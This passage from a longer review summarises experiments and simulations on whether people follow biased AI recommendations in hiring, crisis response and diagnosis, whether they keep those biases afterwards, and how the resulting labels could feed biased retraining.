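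The gap also covers only people still looking for work, so it can shrink without anyone in the underprivileged group gaining. This happened with the base model when employers were prejudiced and only people with good prospects received help. The strongest privileged job seekers found work almost immediately and left the pool, which lowered the average of those who remained. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the five-step wait for people with poor prospects.

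The full model also misclassified individuals. With unprejudiced employers, roughly 10% to 20% of the people it placed in the lower category had good prospects, and it would have placed them in the higher category if they had belonged to the other group. With prejudiced employers, the share was about twice as high, probably because prejudice made underprivileged people wait longer for jobs and the service learned from those waiting times. By definition, the base model makes no errors of this kind. Scher and colleagues see a trade-off between reducing the gap and treating individuals differently because of their group.

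The simulation uses an invented population and settings chosen to produce reasonable results, so the directions of the effects are more informative than their size. In the simulation, there are enough jobs for everyone with sufficient skill, employers' prejudice never changes and training always works as planned. There are also no caseworkers, so everyone with a poor forecast spends five time steps in training. Caseworkers who recognised the misjudged people could send them straight back to the labour market, but they would add their own bias if they overruled the forecasts more readily for privileged job seekers.

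## Experiments on whether people follow biased recommendations

Most of the models and simulations assumed how much people rely on recommendations. Experiments can measure this by comparing the decisions people make with biased recommendations, with neutral ones and with none. These experiments test only how recommendations affect decisions, not whether people keep a bias after the recommendations stop. In this section, bias means unjustified differences in how groups are treated.

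### Choosing three of five résumés

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 American adults to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants read five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers kept those that 40 raters had judged most alike in quality.

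Picking three of the four qualified candidates meant favouring one group by two to one, so the researchers measured which group got the majority. They dropped trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate or in which a mistake had changed how often the software recommended each group, leaving 1,526 of 2,300 trials.

Each recommendation appeared as a green tick or a red cross. Every participant did the first job without recommendations. The other three jobs came in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Moderately biased advice favoured either White or non-White candidates, as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates when ranking similar résumés. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table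 shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and the estimated probability that participants did so.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, for non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
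| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, for non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice or with neutral advice, people chose the two groups at similar rates. The figure for low-paid jobs was lower without advice, but not significantly different from the figure with neutral advice. People matched moderate bias almost exactly and followed severe bias up to 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. However, three of the eight comparisons between moderate bias and no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant.

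If an employer trained its next model on these choices, a moderate bias in the recommendations would pass into the labels almost unchanged. When the recommendations were severely biased, people moved between two thirds and four fifths of the way from their unaided choices to the recommendation, which corresponds to a reliance *w* of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in the recruiters' arithmetic. With *w* at 0.8, the bias never levels off if training amplifies the bias in the labels by 25% or more.

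However, the task made the advice easy to accept. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following a recommendation didn't mean choosing a noticeably weaker candidate. Each participant also saw only two sets of biased recommendations, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

### What weakened the effect, and who took part

Participants also took an implicit association test, either before or after the screening. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words such as "capable" or "unskilled". When participants took it first, their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs was about 13% higher, and their preference for Asian candidates in low-paid jobs was about 13% lower. Wilson and colleagues suggest that taking such tests could help people resist biased advice.

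The evidence for this is weak. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. The 13% is also an average across every kind of advice and no advice at all, so it does not measure resistance to biased advice. Taking the test first had no significant effect on how people responded to the different kinds of advice, and their test scores did not help predict their decisions.

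Thinking poorly of the advice only partly protected people from its influence. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, people who rated the advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than without advice. Among people who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severely biased advice changed decisions by only 4% on average when it fitted racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one. However, only 8% of participants, about 40 people, called the advice poor, and the design spread them over several conditions. Wilson and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

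The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and were not professional recruiters. About 39% had a little experience in hiring or managing employees. Hiring experience did not help predict people's choices, which suggests that it offers little protection against biased recommendations, but managing a few employees differs from screening applicants for a living. A recruiter also answers to an employer and may use the same tool for months. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced professionals.

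### Professionals who knew the advice could discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for some systems, prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, more than half of whom often used decision-support software at work.

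The researchers first asked 528 other people to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models to predict how well each person would do. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the two models, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

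The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many pluses or minuses each applicant received for gender. Participants still followed the generic model as often as the fair one. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices, though EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission body, reports that some remained. Bias by nationality did not fall. Before the task, Germans had said they preferred German applicants and Italians had said they preferred Italians, and the advice did not change how much such preferences affected people's choices.

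The payment may partly explain why the warning had so little effect. Someone who believed men would do better at the sums had a financial reason to accept advice that favoured men. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Naming an action or flagging a risk

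The wording of the advice may matter more than a warning about it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. (This is a different team from the Adam and colleagues who simulated hospital retraining.) Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

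The software randomly described each man as White or African-American, and either identified him as Muslim or did not mention religion. One group received no advice. Four other groups saw advice from a language model, which the researchers had either trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men or left without this bias. The advice either named an action ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or only flagged a risk ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The absence of a flag was equivalent to recommending medical help. Each group had 79 to 102 clinicians and 94 to 114 lay people.

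The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means race or religion made no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Lay people: African-American | Lay people: Muslim |
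|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased, names an action | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased, names an action | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Unbiased, flags a risk | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased, flags a risk | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Biased advice led to significant differences only when it named an action, and clinical training gave little protection against it. When the advice recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.8 times as high as when it recommended medical help, and lay people's odds were 3.8 times as high. A flag from the biased model had no measurable effect on either group.

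Flags may therefore counter bias simply because people pay less attention to them. Lay people did not significantly follow flags from the unbiased model either, so for them the flags were harmless but not much use. Clinicians did respond to those flags, with odds 1.57 times as high. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because these favoured calling the police unreasonably often. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that flags let experts use good advice and reject bad advice, which would be ideal. The plausible range for the clinicians' odds ratio is 1.04 to 2.38 with the unbiased model, which overlaps with the range of 0.57 to 1.33 for the biased one.

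The participants may also have been less fair without advice than they appeared. The summaries stated race and religion openly, and a name, voice or photograph might have brought out more prejudice. The lay sample is less trustworthy than the clinician sample, because the researchers recruited it partly through Facebook and Reddit and had to remove 2,347 duplicate responses, compared with 15 from clinicians.

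Many medical tools display a risk score, which resembles a flag because it doesn't recommend an action. The score becomes more like a recommendation when a hospital attaches an action to it, as with the 10% survival cut-off for ECMO. A developer who wants to limit how much clinicians rely on the score therefore has to consider the hospital's rules as well as the wording on the screen.

### People who corrected or resisted the advice

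People can partly correct advice that comes as a numerical score. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 German speakers assessed eight applicants for each of two technology jobs. For each applicant, they saw a photograph, a short career history and a suitability score from 0 to 100, and they could change the score. For half of the participants, the software scored applicants with a Turkish background 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never put them in the final selection.

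People who saw the biased scores made larger changes, and on average their changes favoured the Turkish applicants. As a rough estimate from the published averages, they narrowed the gap between matched German and Turkish applicants by about 4 points more than people who saw unbiased scores. If the penalty was 10 points, more than half of it remained.

Only 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores said the software favoured Germans, compared with 15 of the 130 who saw unbiased scores. People who made larger changes to the scores were no more likely to report the bias. They may have corrected scores that looked wrong for individual applicants without recognising the pattern. An employer that relies on complaints to discover a biased tool could therefore receive none, even from staff who partly correct its scores. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to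 report the bias. Like Wilson and colleagues' participants, most of these people were not recruiters. Nearly half were students, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources.

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of recommendations can depend on the model that makes them, even when the screen looks the same. The researchers showed American crowdworkers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people who belonged to a given occupation, for example the surgeons in a mix of surgeons and physicians. Names were removed, but pronouns still revealed gender. Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model based on which words appeared in the text, or chosen at random. Bias was the percentage of women correctly identified minus the percentage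 of men, so positive numbers in the table favour women. Asterisks again mark significant differences.

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with the network | Word model alone | People with the word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 9* | 11* | 3 | 23* | 15* |
| Teacher | 10* | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |

When people saw the neural network's recommendations, none of the gaps was significant. This is surprising for paralegals, because the people and the network both favoured women when working alone. Their separate gaps were 9 and 11, which cannot average to the combined gap of 3, so the weighted average that described the recruiters does not fit this case. With the word model's recommendations, the bias towards female paralegals remained, and a significant bias towards male surgeons appeared.

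The difference may come from which mistakes people accepted. Depending on the occupation, they followed 70% to 81% of the word model's wrong recommendations but only 50% to 66% of the network's, about the same as for random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a word-based model easier to understand and so trust it more. But participants saw only the recommendations, so the word model's mistakes may just have looked more convincing. An employer would face a difficult choice between the two, because people identified occupations more accurately with the word model. Chance may also have played a part, since a significant 13-point bias towards male surgeons appeared even when the advice was random.

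Some people choose against a recommendation. In a German hiring experiment, *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, participants without advice often selected candidates of a foreign race, but participants were less likely to select such a candidate when the software recommended one. The paper's suggested explanation is aversion to algorithms. This is negative reliance, like that of the distrustful recruiters in the earlier arithmetic. A firm that introduced such a tool to help minority candidates could hire fewer of them.

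### Advice that treats both groups alike

Two further studies tested whether advice without a group bias widens or narrows the gaps in people's own decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient was a White man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. The physicians answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4 or asked it for advice, and could change their answers.

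Physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman after they saw GPT-4's advice, so the gap in the Black woman's favour barely changed. This is good evidence that physicians will revise their decisions, but it does not show that they can resist biased advice, because GPT-4's suggestions did not differ by race or sex. With one case and 25 physicians per patient, the trial could also have missed a modest change in the gap.

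*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing people a chart of a model's possible ethnic bias makes their decisions fairer. Its 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. They made some decisions alone, some with advice that was balanced across groups, and some with similar advice plus the chart. The difference in a participant's accuracy between Black and White candidates averaged 26.6 points alone, 16.7 with advice, and 11.1 with advice and the chart.

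But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The measure ignored which group the difference favoured, so chance alone produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Someone with a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, whatever their race, would show an average difference of about 27 points alone, 19 with advice and 14 with the chart. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. Even so, their results are close to what chance would produce, so they offer little evidence that the chart helped.

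### Why the results differ

How visible a bias is does not fully explain why some people follow biased advice and others resist it. Most participants in *Michael is better than Mehmet* did not report the bias, yet as a group they partly corrected it. The HR and banking professionals knew about the bias and followed the model anyway. Knowing about a bias probably helps only if people also have a reason to correct it and believe they are allowed to.

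There is better evidence that the form of the advice affects whether people follow it, because Adam and colleagues varied the form while keeping the emergencies the same. The hiring experiments fit the same pattern. Participants who saw Wilson and colleagues' ticks and crosses could only accept or reject a candidate, whereas those given an adjustable score could partly correct it. These experiments also differed in country, task and type of bias, so comparing them is only suggestive.

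In the two studies that showed biased advice to professionals, their experience did little to protect them from its influence. But neither task drew fully on their expertise, since clinicians do not usually decide whether to send the police and HR staff do not usually hire people to add up numbers. A recruiter who has interviewed a candidate, or a nurse who can see the patient, has information that the model lacks and may therefore rely less on the model's advice.

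The stakes in these experiments were also low, as nobody lost a job or received the wrong treatment. Higher stakes could make people check advice more carefully, or make them reluctant to overrule a tool that their employer has approved. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) provide some evidence from real work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They analysed 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters could look at recommended candidates before searching the database themselves, or skip the recommendations. The software's recommendations were less balanced by gender than the lists made by recruiters who skipped them. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

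Recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so this was not a randomised trial. The system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters were probably not deliberately correcting a gender bias. Their own searches may have found candidates whom the software had missed.

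## Experiments on whether people keep the bias

When an employer switches off a biased tool, a recruiter who followed it may return to their own standards, or may have absorbed some of its bias and make different decisions than before. In the calculation about recruiters, their own judgement stayed the same and pulled the labels back towards it at every round. That pull weakens if their judgement drifts towards the model's. In this section, bias means a systematic error of judgement, except in one study about race and gender.

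### A slight lean that a network exaggerated

The best-known evidence comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of online experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, a neural network learned a bias from one group of people and passed it on to another.

Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so they knew the right answers, and exactly half of the arrays were sadder. Participants called 53% of them "more sad". The figure was 57% in the first block of trials and then fell to 52%, so people seem to have largely corrected themselves with practice.

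The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were sadder. The network classified 65% of the arrays as "more sad". To find out why, they trained it again on other sets of labels. The table shows the network's bias after each training, in percentage points above 50%.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
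|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The same small bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but when they were otherwise random, the network gave the favoured answer every time. Glickman and Sharot attribute this to the network using a bias in the labels to improve its predictions, which helps more when the labels are noisy.

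Suppose people call a slightly happy array "more sad" 52% of the time. A network that must give one answer matches the most labels by always answering "more sad", so 52% becomes 100%. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so they were probably this divided on many arrays. With random labels, every array has a 53% chance of being labelled "more sad", and the network does best by always giving that answer. With clean labels, the faces predict the label, so favouring one answer doesn't make the network more accurate.

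In the recruiters' arithmetic, the training factor *a* would be about 1 for the nearly clean labels, 5 for the participants' answers and 17 for the random labels, so it depends on the noise in the labels as well as on the training method. It should also depend on the form of the output. A well-calibrated network that output probabilities would give "more sad" an average probability of about 53%, which adds nothing to the lean. The exaggeration comes from turning each probability into a yes or a no, as a shortlist does.

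### What the network's answers did to new participants

Fifty new participants first judged 150 arrays on their own and called 49.9% of them "more sad". They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each of these, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who saw nobody else's answer changed theirs 4% of the time.

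The more important result is that participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, shifted toward "more sad". They called 56.3% of the arrays "more sad" over the six blocks, and the figure rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. By then, their own bias was about three quarters as large as the network's.

Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied answers from the original group and then judged ten new arrays each. They called 54.8% of these "more sad", which was not significantly different from the original 53%. Another 50 participants saw this second group's answers. Their first answers were "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, and did not drift.

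The network's bias was three times as large as the human partners' bias, so this comparison alone does not show that people learn more readily from a machine. Therefore, one additional group of 50 saw the network's answers but believed they came from people, and another group of 50 saw people's answers but believed they came from a machine.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | First answers "more sad", first block to last |
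|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant change |

The label had a large effect on whether people immediately deferred to the answers they saw. Both the label and the answers themselves contributed to the drift in people's own judgement over time. People who thought human answers came from an AI ended up about as biased as those answers. People who thought the network was a person still picked up about a third of its bias, so calling a tool something other than AI would probably reduce the effect without removing it.

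### Moving dots

The second experiment tested whether people who start without a bias can acquire one. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. Each participant worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of the same average size but in random directions. Participants had to decide how much weight to give the algorithm's answer before they saw it, so they could not copy it.

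On their own, participants' estimates were 0.6 points too high. With the biased algorithm they were 2.7 points too high, while the algorithm with random errors caused no significant shift. The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-up studies, each of two groups of 50 people worked with a single algorithm for five blocks. Those with the biased one overestimated by 5.0 points, and those with the accurate one reduced their average error by 3.6 points. Both effects grew with experience, so the same kind of learning can make people's unaided judgement better or worse.

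Even in the longer study, people absorbed about a fifth of the algorithm's bias, far less than they did with the faces. An error of 25 points in 100 may be easier to notice than a tendency to call ambiguous faces sad.

Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by two different measures the influence was equal. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people were unaware of how strongly the biased algorithm affected them. Some participants may have understood "influence" as "help", but their reports would still be a poor way to find out whether a tool had biased them.

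### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment, with 100 participants, is the closest to hiring. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44% of financial managers.

Participants saw six faces at a time, one from each of six groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 choices, they looked at generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then made 100 more choices. A control group looked at abstract fractal patterns instead. The table shows how often participants chose each group.

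| Face chosen | Before generated images | After | Before fractals | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

How often people chose White men rose by about 6 points after they saw the generated images and fell by 1 point after they saw the fractals, a significant difference. Looking at pictures for a few minutes, without any recommendation, was therefore enough to shift people's choices.

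However, participants judged who was likely to hold the job, not who deserved it. The researchers had also told them that the images were AI-generated pictures of financial managers. Someone who took these images as evidence about the profession would choose more White men without thinking less of the other candidates. It is unclear whether the same person would shortlist applicants differently.

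### One pass through the loop

Glickman and Sharot describe their findings as a feedback loop with a "snowball effect", but the first experiment went around the loop only once. A bias passed from people to a network, and from the network to new people. The researchers did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so they did not measure whether the bias would have kept growing.

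A second network trained on the new participants' answers might have leaned further towards "more sad" than the first. By the last block, the participants' first answers leaned 11 points that way, compared with 3 points in the labels for the first network, and their final answers probably leaned further. But people who learn from the same network may also answer more consistently, and less noise in the labels would mean less exaggeration, so the size of the second network's lean is hard to guess.

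Glickman and Sharot repeated several of the results with new participants, including the one with generated images. Independent teams do not appear to have replicated the experiments yet. Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long the bias lasts. In the first two experiments, participants were still working with the network or algorithm when they made the biased judgements, so those results cannot show whether the bias lasts after people stop using these systems.

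### Errors that remained after the AI was gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI's bias. Participants classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative for a fictitious disease. Each sample was a grid of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the correct answer. Some participants saw a simulated AI's recommendation above each sample. In the first two experiments, the recommendation was right for 50 of 60 samples and always wrong for the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants without the AI's help rarely misclassified these ten samples, so a careful participant could catch the AI's mistakes.

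In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without the AI. Participants who started with the AI misclassified 35% of the critical samples while they had it and 18% afterwards. The comparison group, which never had it, misclassified 6% and then 5%. So nearly half of the additional errors remained after the recommendations stopped.

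In the third experiment, 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples with it and then 33% on their own, which was not a significant drop. Those who started alone misclassified 7%, but this rose to 37% when they used the AI. Practising alone first made no difference, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to protect people.

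The bias also spread to cases the AI had never advised on. In the second and third experiments, the unaided phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. People who had already used the AI classified more of these samples in the direction of its error than people who had not. The averages were 2.9 compared with 2.2 in the second experiment, and 3.7 compared with 2.7 in the third.

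Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had stopped examining the samples closely might have needed time to start again, or they might have learned a new rule from the AI. The results for the evenly divided samples favour the second explanation, since inattention alone would not bias people's answers in a particular direction. A participant who trusts a diagnostic system more than the instructions could reasonably learn such a rule and treat samples near the middle as an exception.

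Noticing mistakes was not enough to prevent the effect. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used the AI said they detected errors in its recommendations, as did 81% of all participants in the third. The effect also varied widely from person to person. In the assisted phases, the standard deviations of the error rates were about as large as the averages, which suggests that some people copied the mistake nearly every time and others hardly at all.

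Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but they tested people immediately after the recommendations stopped. In later experiments with the same task, the whole session took about 14 minutes. The results show that the bias continues after the recommendations stop, but they don't show whether it lasts until the next day.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 first-year and third-year medical students. Half of them worked with the AI for the first 60 samples, and they made more errors on the critical samples than the other students, both with the AI and afterwards. The students got no feedback on their accuracy in either phase. The study shows that medical students can acquire such a bias, but because the disease was again fictitious, it doesn't show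 whether medical knowledge would have protected them in a real diagnosis.

### Warnings about AI error

If people keep an AI's errors because they trust it too much, warning them that it can make mistakes might help. Vicente and Matute tested this in three further experiments with the tissue samples, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). The AI was again always wrong about one kind of sample, which made up a sixth of the total.

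In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read a general statement that AI can reduce human error. Half of them then read a warning that such systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never received the AI's recommendations. The table shows how often people misclassified the critical samples. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

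| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had read about the risk of error made fewer errors after the AI was gone, but the effects were modest and the statistical support is uneven. Partial eta squared measures effect size as the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors in the analysis are set aside. For the information people received, it was about 4% in each of the first two experiments. It was 14.5% for the groups in the third, but that mostly reflects the difference between having the AI and not having it.

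In the first experiment, the group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted phase. Without the AI, these groups no longer differed significantly. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups also did not differ significantly, so there is only weak evidence for the advice to emphasise errors rather than accuracy. The second experiment gives the clearest support, because the overall difference was significant and did not change noticeably when the AI was switched off.

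In the third experiment, the warning did not significantly reduce errors while people had the AI. Vicente and Matute still conclude that it protected people afterwards, because only the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. This is a weak argument, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The warned group's 15% was also more than twice the 6% for people who had never had the AI. None of the three experiments gave clear evidence that a warning stopped the bias from spreading to evenly divided samples.

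Lack of information about the AI's accuracy was probably not the main problem. In the first experiment, the uninformed group followed the wrong recommendations most often, even though its estimate that 22% were wrong was the closest of the three groups' estimates to the true 17%. People can know roughly how often a system is wrong without being able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

In a study outside hiring and healthcare, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI that suggested text biased towards one position. Scientific American reports that participants' attitudes moved towards that position, even among those who used none of the suggested text. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither warning people beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards reduced the shift.

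The results may differ because people warned about the tissue samples can look at the cells again and find the right answer, whereas they have nothing to check an opinion on a social issue against. Assessing an applicant is probably closer to judging a social issue, and the HR and banking professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a discriminatory model despite a warning. Warnings about bias can also make people trust a fair model less, according to research cited by Vicente and Matute.

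### From laboratory tasks to professional work

The network's exaggeration of a bias probably carries over best to hiring and medicine, because it depends on noisy labels and yes-or-no outputs rather than on how people react to a machine. Real labels can be noisy too, as when senior emergency physicians disagreed over triage levels. It is harder to predict from these experiments how much a recruiter or nurse would absorb a model's bias, because the tasks deliberately gave people no expertise to fall back on. Someone with 20 years of experience has firmer standards than someone who learned a rule about coloured cells five minutes ago, but may also use the same tool every day for years.

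Feedback also matters because it can correct a mistaken rule. A doctor often finds out what was wrong with a patient, but a recruiter gets no such feedback on rejected applicants. In this respect, hiring is more like the laboratory tasks than medicine is.

Professionals may also discount a model's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. People who discount a model may pick up less of its bias. But the radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. When a radiologist's judgement and a prediction are based on the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, and a radiologist who overlooks this could become too confident in an error the model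 also makes.

Performance measures may not reveal a change in how people make decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), lay participants without recommendations needed strong evidence before they said yes. With recommendations, they said yes more readily, although their overall performance stayed the same. The experiment measured this shift only while people had the recommendations. If it persisted afterwards, an employer or hospital that tracked only staff accuracy could miss it.

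### A nurse practitioner and a silent trial

There is one documented case of a possible lasting change in a clinic. Kwong and colleagues published it in NEJM AI, and their hospital, SickKids in Toronto, describes it in *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. The hospital's account is about one nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard, although Vicente and Matute describe a change in a group of clinicians. Rickard sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage. She also oversaw a model that predicted from ultrasound images how serious a child's condition was.

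Rickard gradually found that she could anticipate how the model would classify an image. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%. Kwong and colleagues call this "induced belief revision" and distinguish two forms. A clinician can develop an intuition from collecting and labelling data for a model, or from repeatedly seeing its inputs and outputs.

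The hospital considers the change beneficial because fewer children had an invasive test. It says Rickard changed nothing else in her practice. But this is one clinician without a comparison group, and three more years of experience could also have made her more confident in reading ultrasounds. The hospital does not say in its account whether she missed any blockages as a result.

Rickard began to predict the model's outputs during a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model on current patients without using its predictions in their care. *The silent trial* describes how a separate research team recorded the predictions from August to December 2020, while the clinical team was not supposed to see them. The label was whether a child eventually needed surgery, which is partly a clinical decision. The researchers then used the trial's results to refine the model.

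There is no evidence that Rickard's exposure affected those labels. But if a clinician's judgement can shift in this way, a model can influence the data for its next version even when it shows no recommendation. This could also affect any comparison with "unaided" decisions made by people who have used the model before. A hospital that wanted decisions free of the model's influence would need staff who had never worked with it, and there would be fewer of them the longer it was in use.

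## Hiring and job-placement systems in use

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case of bias in hiring software, but nobody observed a feedback loop in it. The penalty that the tool learned for the word "women's" shows only how a model can pick up bias from past records. A loop would also have required recruiters to follow the tool and Amazon to train a later version on their decisions.

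Records from other systems cover some of the later steps, such as how software sorts real applicants and what managers do with the lists it produces. None of the cases here includes a comparison of successive models, so it is always an inference that decisions made with software's help affect a retrained model. In this section, bias means a difference in how groups are treated, though the records often don't show whether relevant differences between the groups explain part of it.

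### One vendor and 156 employers

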